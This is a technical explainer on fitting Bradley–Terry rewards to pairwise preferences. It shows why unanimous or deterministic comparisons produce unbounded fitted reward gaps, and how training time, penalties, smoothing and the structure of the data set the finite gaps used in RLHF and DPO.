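# Unbounded reward gaps from unanimous or deterministic pairwise preferences

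## Pairwise comparisons and how rewards are fitted to them

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, called post-training, part of which uses comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user or another language model. The standard record contains only the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, so it omits how much better the winner was and whether the judge hesitated.

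Most training algorithms need numerical rewards, and the usual way to get them from pairwise choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model works well when judges occasionally disagree, but if they all always choose the same one of two responses, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards has no finite value, even if the judges hardly care which response they get.

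### The Bradley–Terry model

Give each response a hidden strength, some positive number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A response of strength 3 beats a response of strength 1 three times out of four. If we write each strength as e^r, the score r can be any number at all, positive or negative, and this score is the reward. The choice probability becomes

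P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, Δ. Solving the formula for Δ gives Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that A wins. This is the natural logarithm of the odds, usually called the log-odds or the logit of p. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that A wins, 1.10 to 75%, 2.20 to 90%, 4.60 to 99% and 6.91 to 99.9%.

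The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two responses' rewards, so adding 100 to both rewards leaves them unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt has no effect on these probabilities. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. Practitioners often fix the zero point by convention, for instance by shifting the rewards so they average zero on each prompt.

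The Bradley–Terry model makes fairly strong assumptions about judges. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles, along with differences in taste between annotators, among the ways real preferences violate the model's assumptions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

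### Fitting the gap

Suppose four judges compare A with B, and three of them pick A. Which gap fits this record best?

The standard answer is maximum likelihood: choose the gap under which the observed votes would have been most probable. If the judges vote independently, the probability of these particular votes is σ(Δ) three times over, multiplied once by 1 − σ(Δ) for the dissenter. Products are awkward to handle, so statisticians take the logarithm, which turns them into sums and leaves the location of the maximum alone. The log-likelihood is

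3 · log σ(Δ) + log(1 − σ(Δ)).

At Δ = 0 the log-likelihood is −2.77. At Δ = 3 it falls to −3.19, because a gap that large makes the one dissenting vote very unlikely. The slope of the log-likelihood is 3 − 4σ(Δ), which reaches zero when σ(Δ) = 3/4, so the fitted gap is log 3 = 1.10, with a log-likelihood of −2.25. For a single pair, the fitted probability equals the observed vote share, and the gap is its logit. The dissenting vote contributes log(1 − σ(Δ)), the only term in the sum that pushes the gap down.

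Real datasets contain thousands of prompts, and nobody fits a separate number for each response. Engineers instead train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs one score for a prompt and a response together. The loss for one comparison, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-likelihood:

−log σ(Δ), with Δ = reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one.

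Some papers write the same loss as log(1 + e^(−Δ)). Averaging it over the dataset extends the four-judge calculation to every recorded choice, with one term for each. After training, the reward model can score responses that no judge saw.

### From rewards to a trained model

A reward model only scores text, but the aim is a language model that writes better text. The two standard ways to get one both treat the language model as a *policy*, written π, that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Both start from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the same model after it has learned to follow instructions by imitating examples.

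The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains the reward model first, and then adjusts the policy to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

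This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Maximizing that is the same as minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by a constant Z, chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity to minimize turns out to be the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions match. The optimum is therefore the new distribution itself:

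π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or in short, π proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, so in practice a reinforcement learning algorithm works towards the optimum by sampling. But the formula makes it easy to see what a given gap does to the policy. For two responses Z cancels, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(Δ/β). The logarithm of that factor is the log-ratio gap, h:

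h = log(π(A)/π(B)) − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)).

At the optimum, h = Δ/β. If the gap is the four judges' log 3 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B, which matches the judges' votes. With β = 0.5 it produces A nine times as often, and with β = 0.1 the factor is 3^10, or 59,049. The two smaller values are ordinary settings; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. A finite gap from a vote that was not unanimous can therefore almost eliminate B from the policy's output.

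The newer route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to skip the reward model. They solved the optimum for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and we can read that reward off the policy's own probabilities. The first term is the implicit reward. The second contains the intractable Z, but Z depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model only uses differences between responses to the same prompt. It drops out. What remains is Δ = βh, and putting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

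−log σ(βh),

with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. It is the reward-model loss with βh in the place of Δ, and it contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can compute directly. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up relative to that of the rejected one. The chosen response need not become more likely in absolute terms: as Lambert notes, both probabilities often fall, and the rejected response's falls further. Each step has a weight of β · σ(−βh), which is β times the probability that the current fit still gives to the choice the judge did not make.

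For the four judges, the DPO loss is lowest at βh = log 3, so h is 10.99 when β = 0.1, the same as on the older route. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) state the general result in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where they write τ for β. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches its optimum, the two routes have the same best policy. Real reward models do not reach that optimum, which is the basis for the objection that DPO overfits.

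### Current use

Lambert writes that around the release of ChatGPT, the accepted recipe had three steps: instruction tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. Recipes now have more stages, and much of the reinforcement learning uses *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether the answer is right. Some developers use only these rewards. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), answers to every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data could be checked this way, so its developers trained no reward model.

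Learned rewards are still used for qualities that a program cannot check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an RLHF stage, after the stages with verifiable rewards, to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, runs reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model instead of using DPO, so that the reward applies to what the policy currently writes rather than to a fixed set of old pairs. The reward model need not be a Bradley–Terry model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses generative reward models, which are language models that write their judgements as text, and cites recent work in which they generalized better than Bradley–Terry models.

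DPO is also common, mostly as one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies it after supervised fine-tuning, and *Thomson* (2026) uses two rounds of it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) trains its small models with an online variant, in which a reward model ranks pairs sampled from the policy during training. Lambert interprets the comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and he thinks developers keep using it because it is simple. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes, so this account is based mainly on open ones.

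### Three records that look the same

A pair of options A and B is *unanimous* if the dataset contains at least one choice of A over B and none of B over A. Very different situations can produce a unanimous pair.

If only one judge labels a pair, and only once, the vote share must be 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues define the true preference probability as an average over the people one might ask, and treat each label as a single random draw from it. If 80% of people prefer A, a single label has an 80% chance of favouring A, and when it does, the record looks the same as if everyone preferred A.

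Agreement among several judges is better evidence than one judge's choice, but it takes many judges to establish much. With the same 80% majority, three judges all pick A about 51% of the time, five do so 33% of the time, and ten do so about 11% of the time. Even twenty votes out of twenty leave room for doubt, since a true probability of 0.86 of picking A produces that result about 5% of the time.

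Dissent might also be impossible, however many more votes anyone collected. The true choice probability is then exactly 1, and the preference is *deterministic*. Whether it is deterministic depends on whose preference is being measured. In the definition that Azar and colleagues use, each person has a fixed answer, and the randomness comes from who is asked. Labels from a population that splits 80 to 20 therefore don't reflect a deterministic preference, even though labels from any one member would.

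Some synthetic preference labels are deterministic even though no judge has compared the responses. The DPO stage in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses pairs in which the chosen response always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Relabelling a pair by this rule would always give the same result, but people might well disagree about which response is better on an easy prompt. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs labelled by a heuristic of this kind in Olmo 3's DPO data, and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. The DPO loss treats pairs from either group the same way as a pair on which a hundred people agreed.

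Even a truly deterministic preference can be weak. A careful judge comparing two responses that are identical except for a typo may pick the clean one every time, even if the difference hardly matters to them.

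## Why a pair with no dissent has no finite fitted gap

The calculation for the four judges works for any vote count. If A wins k of n comparisons with B, the log-likelihood of the record is

k · log σ(Δ) + (n − k) · log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and its slope is k − nσ(Δ). As long as the slope is positive, a larger gap makes the record more probable. The slope reaches zero where σ(Δ) = k/n, so the fitted gap is

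Δ = log(k/(n − k)),

the logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses.

| A's record against B | Fitted choice probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| n of n | 1 | no finite value |

In the last row the formula divides by zero. Without dissenting votes, the log-likelihood has only its first term, n · log σ(Δ), whose slope is n(1 − σ(Δ)). Since σ(Δ) is below 1 at every finite gap, the slope is always positive, and a larger gap always fits better. The log-likelihood rises towards 0, the value it would have if the model gave the recorded votes probability 1, but no finite gap reaches 0.

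Strictly speaking, then, the maximum-likelihood gap doesn't exist, and "infinite gap" is shorthand for a likelihood that keeps rising as the gap grows. This is true whether there is one unanimous vote or a million, because n multiplies the slope but can't change its sign. It is also true however weak the preference is, so it applies even to a judge who always picks the response without the typo but hardly cares.

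### How little the data say about large gaps

The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, but the increases soon become tiny. If ten votes all favor A, the probability of that record is 93.5% under a gap of 5, 99.95% under a gap of 10, and 99.999998% under a gap of 20. A gap of 10 implies one dissenting vote in about 22,000 and a gap of 20 implies one in about 485 million, so telling them apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons of the same two responses.

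A unanimous record rules out small gaps. Ten votes out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time if the true gap were below 1.05. The same threshold is 3.49 for a hundred out of a hundred and 5.81 for a thousand out of a thousand. This lower limit grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of votes, but there is no upper limit.

A few dissenting votes make the fitted gap finite, but it remains badly measured if the preference is nearly certain. Differentiating Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the sensitivity of the gap to the choice probability:

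dΔ/dp = 1/(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of the fitted gap with respect to p, 1/(p(1 − p)), is 4 at p = 0.5, 101 at p = 0.99 and about 1,001 at p = 0.999. If 100 votes are evenly split, changing one from B to A raises the fitted gap by 0.04. If A already has 98 votes, the same change raises the gap by 0.70, from 3.89 to 4.60, and the next one makes it infinite.

The same quantity, p(1 − p), determines the sampling error. With n comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons when p is 0.5 and about 2,500 when p is 0.99. Statisticians call p(1 − p) the Fisher information of one comparison, a measure of how much we can learn about the gap from it. This information falls towards zero as the preference becomes certain.

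Errors in near-certain gaps also spread to pairs that nobody compared. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j, so two recorded preferences imply a third. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) prove that the implied probability can change faster than a recorded one by any factor, provided the recorded one is close enough to 1 and the other recorded pair's gap nearly offsets its gap. Their theory doesn't cover exact unanimity, because their definition of a preference model keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

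In their example, k beats j with probability 0.02, a gap of −3.89. If i beats k with probability 0.9801, that gap is 3.90, the two cancel, and the model puts i against j at 50%. If i beats k with probability 0.9999, the gap is 9.21, and i beats j 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 0.96 for this last figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one version, dogs beat cats in 99% of the samples, the share in which cats beat birds varied from 0 to 1, and no sample compared dogs with birds. Small changes in that share could move a trained model's preferences on comparisons it had not been taught from near 0 to near 1. At 50% instead of 99%, the swings were much smaller. Some large swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli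 tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimization.

Xu and Kankanhalli call the difference between 0.9801 and 0.9999 minor, which is true only on the probability scale. On the reward scale, the difference is 5.3, more than the whole gap of a 99% preference. In practice, a modest number of votes isn't enough to distinguish the two. Fifty comparisons would produce about one dissenting vote on average at 0.9801 and almost certainly none at 0.9999.

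### More than two responses

When several responses have been compared with one another, whether a pair's gap is finite depends on more than that pair's votes. Lester Ford published the exact condition in 1957. As Butler and Whelan (2000) state it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, all the estimates exist if and only if there is no way to divide the responses into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. The condition also fails if some division has no comparisons between the two groups.

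*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows why the likelihood has no maximum at finite rewards when the items divide this way. Doubling the strength of every item in the winning group adds log 2 to each of their rewards. Gaps within each group stay the same, so results within the groups are as probable as before. Every result between the groups becomes more probable because the winning side is now stronger. The likelihood therefore rises, and it rises again each time we repeat the doubling, without end.

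Butler and Whelan turn Ford's condition into a test that sorts every pair. They draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each recorded comparison. Then, for any two items i and j, they check whether the arrows lead from one to the other, directly or through other items.

- If there are routes in both directions, the fitted gap is finite.
- If there is a route from i to j but none back, the fitted probability that i beats j is 1 and the gap is infinite.
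- If there is no route either way, the gap is undetermined, and any value fits equally well.

To see why the test works, suppose each item has a score and no winner scores below the item it beat. Adding a positive multiple of these scores to the rewards makes no recorded choice less probable, and it makes every recorded choice between items with unequal scores more probable. Gaps can therefore grow without limit wherever such scores can differ. A route from i to j forces i to score at least as high as j. Routes in both directions force the scores to be equal, so the gap cannot grow this way. A standard algorithm finds all the routes among t items in time proportional to t³, after which ordinary fitting methods can estimate the finite gaps. Butler and Whelan point out that without this check, an iterative fitting program may run until it reaches its iteration limit.

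The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, which supplies the terms for these situations. In *complete separation*, some set of scores puts the winner above the loser in every recorded choice. Every recorded choice then has a fitted probability of 1, and the likelihood approaches 1. In *quasi-complete separation*, some set of scores never puts a loser above the winner and puts the winner higher in at least one choice, but every such set ties the winner and loser in at least one other. Some fitted probabilities are then 1, but the likelihood approaches a number below 1. In *overlap*, the only scores that never put a loser above the winner are all equal, and every gap is finite.

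Butler and Whelan's first example has four teams, which here can be four responses, a, b, c and d, to one prompt. Judges compare a with b twice and split, and they do the same with c and d. They compare a with c once and choose a. Every response has won and lost at least once, but a's win over c is the only comparison between {a, b} and {c, d}, so the first group has won every comparison between the two, which is called quasi-complete separation. That single vote makes the fitted gap infinite for all four pairs that cross the groups, including the three pairs that nobody compared.

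If d now beats b once, the arrows lead from every response to every other, and all six gaps become finite. Responses a and d have each won two of their three comparisons, while b and c have each won one of three. The fit gives a and d the same reward, log 2 ≈ 0.69 above the reward of b and c, so every comparison in the record has fitted odds of two to one.

| Comparisons between {a, b} and {c, d} | r(a) − r(b) | r(c) − r(d) | r(a) − r(c) | r(a) − r(d) | r(b) − r(c) | r(b) − r(d) |
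|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| a beats c | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| a beats c, d beats b | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

One vote reduced four gaps from infinity to 0.69 or less and reversed the order of b and d. The only vote between a and c is still unanimous in the last row, but their gap is finite because a chain of other choices leads from c back to a. A unanimous pair therefore has an infinite gap only when no such chain exists.

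### When a large comparison study can avoid the problem

Ford's condition can only be checked once the votes have been collected. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, work out in advance how likely it is to hold, given the true rewards and the plan of which items to compare. Their results allow winning probabilities to come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 as the number of items grows, whereas most earlier results assumed that they stay some fixed distance away.

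Bong and Rinaldo give each compared pair a weight equal to its share of all n comparisons multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. A pair with a near-certain outcome gets little weight, even if judges compare it often. The weights form a matrix whose second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how well the informative comparisons connect the items. It is zero if the items fall into unconnected groups, and close to zero if only lopsided comparisons join two groups. Bong and Rinaldo prove that if λ₂ is at least 2 · log(d)/n for d items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. This bound is 20% for 100 items and 2% for 10,000. For four or fewer items it is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

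Under a stronger requirement on λ₂, they also bound the error of the fitted rewards. Because the likelihood is so flat at large gaps, their bound is looser for large errors than the usual squared-error bound. But it depends much more on the gaps between items that judges compared than on the gap between the best and worst items in the collection. This favours comparing items of similar quality.

Intermediate responses can reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large gap. Suppose A beats B at odds of 1,024 to 1. Based on the standard error for a single pair, measuring the gap directly with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 25,650 comparisons. If four intermediate responses divide the gap into five steps, each with odds of 4 to 1, then about 780 comparisons per step, or 3,900 in total, give the same precision. This reduction depends on gaps adding up exactly as the Bradley–Terry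 model assumes.

More recent theory also emphasizes how comparisons connect the items. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for each pair separately, using a measure from electrical circuits that is small when many short chains of comparisons join the two items.

### Why preference datasets usually fail the condition

Language-model preference data rarely have many routes of any kind between responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of reward modelling in which each comparison involves two candidate responses to the same prompt. The test portion of Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, which Xu and Kankanhalli used, has 8,552 samples, each with one partial conversation, one chosen completion and one rejected completion.

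If every response had its own free reward, the graph of such a dataset would consist of thousands of separate arrows, each from a winner to a loser. With two responses per prompt, only a repeat comparison with the opposite result could create a path from the loser back to the winner, and a pair with one label has no repeats. The data are therefore completely separated, and the fitted gap in every pair is infinite.

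Collecting more labels for each pair makes unanimity less likely, but only slowly. If n judges each pick A independently with probability p, they all pick A with probability p^n and all pick B with probability (1 − p)^n. In a proof, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) sums these probabilities over all compared pairs to bound the risk that any pair is unanimous. If each pair gets only one label and 80% of people agree on each pair, the infinite gap favours the less popular response in one pair out of five on average.

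In a dataset of 10,000 separate pairs, each with a true 80% majority, getting a 95% chance of some dissent on every pair takes 55 votes per pair, or 550,000 in all. The number of votes needed grows quickly as the majorities become more lopsided.

If an automated judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, collecting more votes from it will never produce a finite fitted gap. Asking it a thousand times gives a thousand identical answers. The likelihood is computed as if those answers were independent votes, so the lower limit on the gap rises to 5.81 even though the repeats add no information.

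A real reward model computes every score from one shared set of weights, so choices about one prompt affect the scores for others. A dissenting judgement about a similar pair can therefore limit a gap even when the pair's own judgements are unanimous. Separation then depends on whether some setting of the network's weights ranks every training pair the way the judges did. If one does, and the last layer is linear, doubling that layer's weights doubles every gap and lowers every term of the loss, so the loss has no minimum. If every setting gets some pairs wrong, scaling up the scores eventually raises the loss on those pairs by more than it lowers the loss on the rest.

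In *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, Fujii (2023) trained a small network on comparisons between two images of handwritten digits. The higher digit always won, and ties were decided at random. The network's average scores for 2 and 1 differed by only 3.58, which implies that 2 wins with a probability of 97.3%, although under the rule it always wins. The average scores for 9 and 0 differed by 21.8, although a win for 9 over 0 is no more certain than a win for 2 over 1.

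Fujii attributes the finite gap between 1 and 2 to unclear handwriting, since some images that look like a 1 are really a 7 or a 9. The network must give similar scores to images that look alike, so these ambiguous images act like dissenting votes. But Fujii also trained for only five passes through the data. Stopping early keeps gaps finite even when the labels are perfectly separable, and so does a prior that favours small rewards.

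## What sets the size of the gap in a trained reward model

For a unanimous pair, a larger reward gap always fits the votes better, so the votes alone cannot determine the finite gap in a trained reward model. That gap depends on when training stopped, any penalty in the loss, and the other pairs in the dataset.

### Training time

Take one unanimous pair and treat its gap as a free number that starts at 0. The loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and gradient descent repeatedly moves Δ a small distance down its slope. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the gap grows at the rate

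dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

where t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1.

Once t is large, e^Δ is much bigger than Δ, so Δ is close to log t. The gap is 2.18 at t = 10, 4.57 at t = 100 and 9.21 at t = 10,000. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the gap.

This equation does not include the strength of the preference. Suppose 80% of people prefer A in one pair and 99% prefer A in another, and the dataset has one label for each pair, both favouring A. The two gaps then grow at the same rate. Training would have to stop at t = 4.4 to give the first pair its true gap of 1.39, and at t = 103 to give the second its true gap of 4.60.

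The number of votes affects the gap. If the loss sums over n unanimous votes, the gap grows n times as fast, which adds about log n to it after long training. The effect is stronger at the start of training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows that after one gradient step from equal rewards, the gap between two responses is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses), so ten unanimous votes produce ten times the gap of one.

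In a real reward model the responses share weights, but the growth can still be logarithmic. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for linear models. Imagine a reward model with fixed internal features, in which training changes only the last layer, a weight vector w. The gap for a pair is w · x, where x is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. If some w ranks every pair as the judges did, gradient descent leads to

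w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. Every gap then grows without limit, but not at the same speed. A pair whose gap under ŵ is 1 grows like log t, and a pair whose gap under ŵ is 3 grows three times as fast. The ratio between the two depends on how the network represents the responses, which may have little to do with how much the judges care.

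The original proof requires a small step size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large constant step sizes. The choice of optimizer can change the ratios, though. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not converge to the direction of ŵ.

The network's representations of the responses also affect how quickly a gap starts to grow. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update from one comparison depends on σ(−Δ) multiplied by the distance D between the representations of the two responses. For a single pair with fixed features, the equation above becomes Δ + e^Δ = D²t + 1, so doubling the distance eventually adds log 4 = 1.39 to the gap. A pair that differs only by a typo has a small D, so its gap grows slowly. The same is true of correct code paired with a copy containing one fatal error,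 even though that preference is strong. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance raised one small model's accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%.

In practice, most developers stop training a reward model after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert. A rising loss on held-out pairs can indicate overfitting, but it doesn't always mean that the model is ranking pairs less accurately. If the model keeps ranking even one held-out pair wrongly, that pair's gap grows in the wrong direction and its loss grows like log t, even if the model gets better at ranking the others. Soudry and colleagues observed this in an image classifier, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000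 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

### Penalties and added votes

A penalty on large gaps makes the best gap finite, however long training lasts. The *ridge* penalty subtracts (λ/2)Δ² from the log-likelihood. With n unanimous votes, the slope of what remains is nσ(−Δ) − λΔ, so the best gap satisfies

nσ(−Δ) = λΔ.

As the gap grows from 0, the left side falls from n/2 towards 0 and the right side rises from 0, so the two sides are equal at exactly one gap. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a normal prior on the gap with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The gap depends only on the ratio n/λ, so ten times as many votes have the same effect as a penalty one tenth as strong. The gap is 0.40 when the ratio is 1, 1.63 when it is 10 and 3.36 when it is 100.

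Another correction adds half a vote to each side. It follows from a method that the statistician David Firth published in 1993 to reduce bias in maximum-likelihood estimates, which adds half the logarithm of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a single pair the information is n · σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the method adds

½ log σ(Δ) + ½ log(1 − σ(Δ)),

plus a constant. This is exactly what half a vote for A and half a vote for B would add. A's record becomes n + ½ wins and ½ a loss, and the fitted gap is

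Δ = log((n + ½)/½) = log(2n + 1).

The resulting gap rises with the number of judges who agree, however much they think is at stake. It is 1.10 for one judge, 3.04 for ten and 5.30 for a hundred. A response without a typo gets a fitted advantage of 5.30 over one with the typo if a hundred judges all prefer it, but a response with a safe dose gets only 1.10 over one with a lethal dose if a single doctor makes the choice.

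Adding half a vote to each side is also only one choice. With n unanimous votes, adding ε votes to each side gives a gap of log((n + ε)/ε). For n = 10, the gap is 2.40 if ε = 1 and 6.91 if ε = 0.01.

The same idea works for larger sets of comparisons that fail Ford's condition. Conner and Grant had proposed adding ε wins in each direction between every two items, including items that had never been compared. Yan (2014) shows in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* that the order of the items can then depend on ε, and instead adds the ε wins only to pairs with at least one comparison. Unique estimates then exist if and only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through others.

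In Yan's example, a beat b twice and lost once, a beat c once, and c beat d twice and lost once. Converting the published strengths to rewards gives these gaps:

| ε | a over b (2 wins, 1 loss) | a over c (1 win, no losses) | a over d (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.91 | 7.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 2.40 | 3.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The order a, b, c, d is the same in every row. As ε shrinks, the gap between a and b approaches log 2, because the votes determine it, while the gaps that depend on a's single unbeaten record grow without limit. For a league of m teams, Yan suggests ε = √(log m / m). This gives 0.329 for the 32 teams of the 2008 American football season, when the Detroit Lions won no games. The size of the Lions' deficit therefore depends partly on the number of teams.

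Some recent training methods rely on priors in the same way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) ranks a model's own arguments in a tournament and uses a prior to keep the scores of undefeated and winless arguments finite. The reward is this score minus a length penalty with a fixed weight, so a stronger prior also makes a win offset less extra length. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty to the loss and proves that the optimal predicted probability for each pair is then strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that each output can be set independently, so a network with shared weights might not reach that optimum.

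Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, has no explicit penalty, but for a unanimous pair it turns out to be equivalent to ridge. Each epoch first updates the rewards and then moves every label y, which starts at 1, part of the way towards the model's own prediction. In their continuous-time version, with step sizes α for the rewards and κ for the labels, a unanimous pair follows

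dΔ/dt = αn(y − σ(Δ)) and dy/dt = κ(σ(Δ) − y).

The quantity Δ/(αn) + y/κ is therefore constant. It starts at 1/κ, and movement stops when y = σ(Δ), which gives nσ(−Δ) = (κ/α)Δ. This is the ridge condition with λ = κ/α. The paper's claim that a gap of 0 is the only resting point holds only if the record contains some dissent. With endless smoothing, a pair with 99 votes out of 100 would therefore end up with no gap, while a pair with 100 out of 100 would keep one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by stopping while the labels of frequently compared pairs have hardly moved.

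### Borrowing dissent from similar pairs

A network that gives similar pairs the same gap in effect pools their votes. Suppose it gives the same gap to 100 pairs, each with a clean response and one containing a typo. Each pair has one label, and the judges picked the clean response in 97 of them. The gap that minimizes the loss is the same as for a single pair with 97 votes against 3, which is log(97/3) = 3.48, so the three dissenting labels limit the gap for all 100 pairs.

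This kind of pooling can recover the true gap even when each pair has only one label. If 80% of people agree on each of many pairs, and the network treats those pairs alike, about one label in five will go against the majority, and the fitted gap will be close to the true value of 1.39.

The limit disappears if the network can distinguish the dissenting pairs from the rest, even by memorizing quirks of their wording. The gaps then keep growing, as they do in the linear case. The limit also disappears if the labels follow a rule, because similar pairs then have no dissenting labels among them. In the Instella-MoE data, where the chosen response always comes from the larger of two models, a network that recognizes the larger model's style can get every pair right and widen the gaps for as long as training continues.

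A gap that depends on dissent from other pairs also depends on the mix of data. If engineers add 900 more typo pairs and the judges pick the clean response in all of them, the pooled gap rises from 3.48 to log(997/3) = 5.81, even though the judgments on the first 100 haven't changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that if no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on how the compared responses were sampled.

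### The underfitted-reward explanation

Azar and colleagues use the finite gaps of real reward models to explain why RLHF may be more robust than DPO. In practice, a reward model never reaches the infinite gaps that fit unanimous pairs best. They call this underfitting and argue that it is crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. They report no measurements and cite only a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues for the claim that regularizing the reward model matters in practice.

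The mechanism is valid but limited. Only an infinite gap removes the rejected response from the optimal policy entirely, but a finite gap divided by a small β still moves the policy a long way. With β = 0.1, stopping at t = 1 gives a gap of only 0.44, yet the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 84. With longer training, the gap grows slowly, but the factor is approximately t^(1/β), so at this β, training the reward model ten times longer multiplies the odds by roughly another ten billion. DPO runs also stop after a finite number of steps, so the argument holds only if the reward model is further from its optimum than the DPO policy is.

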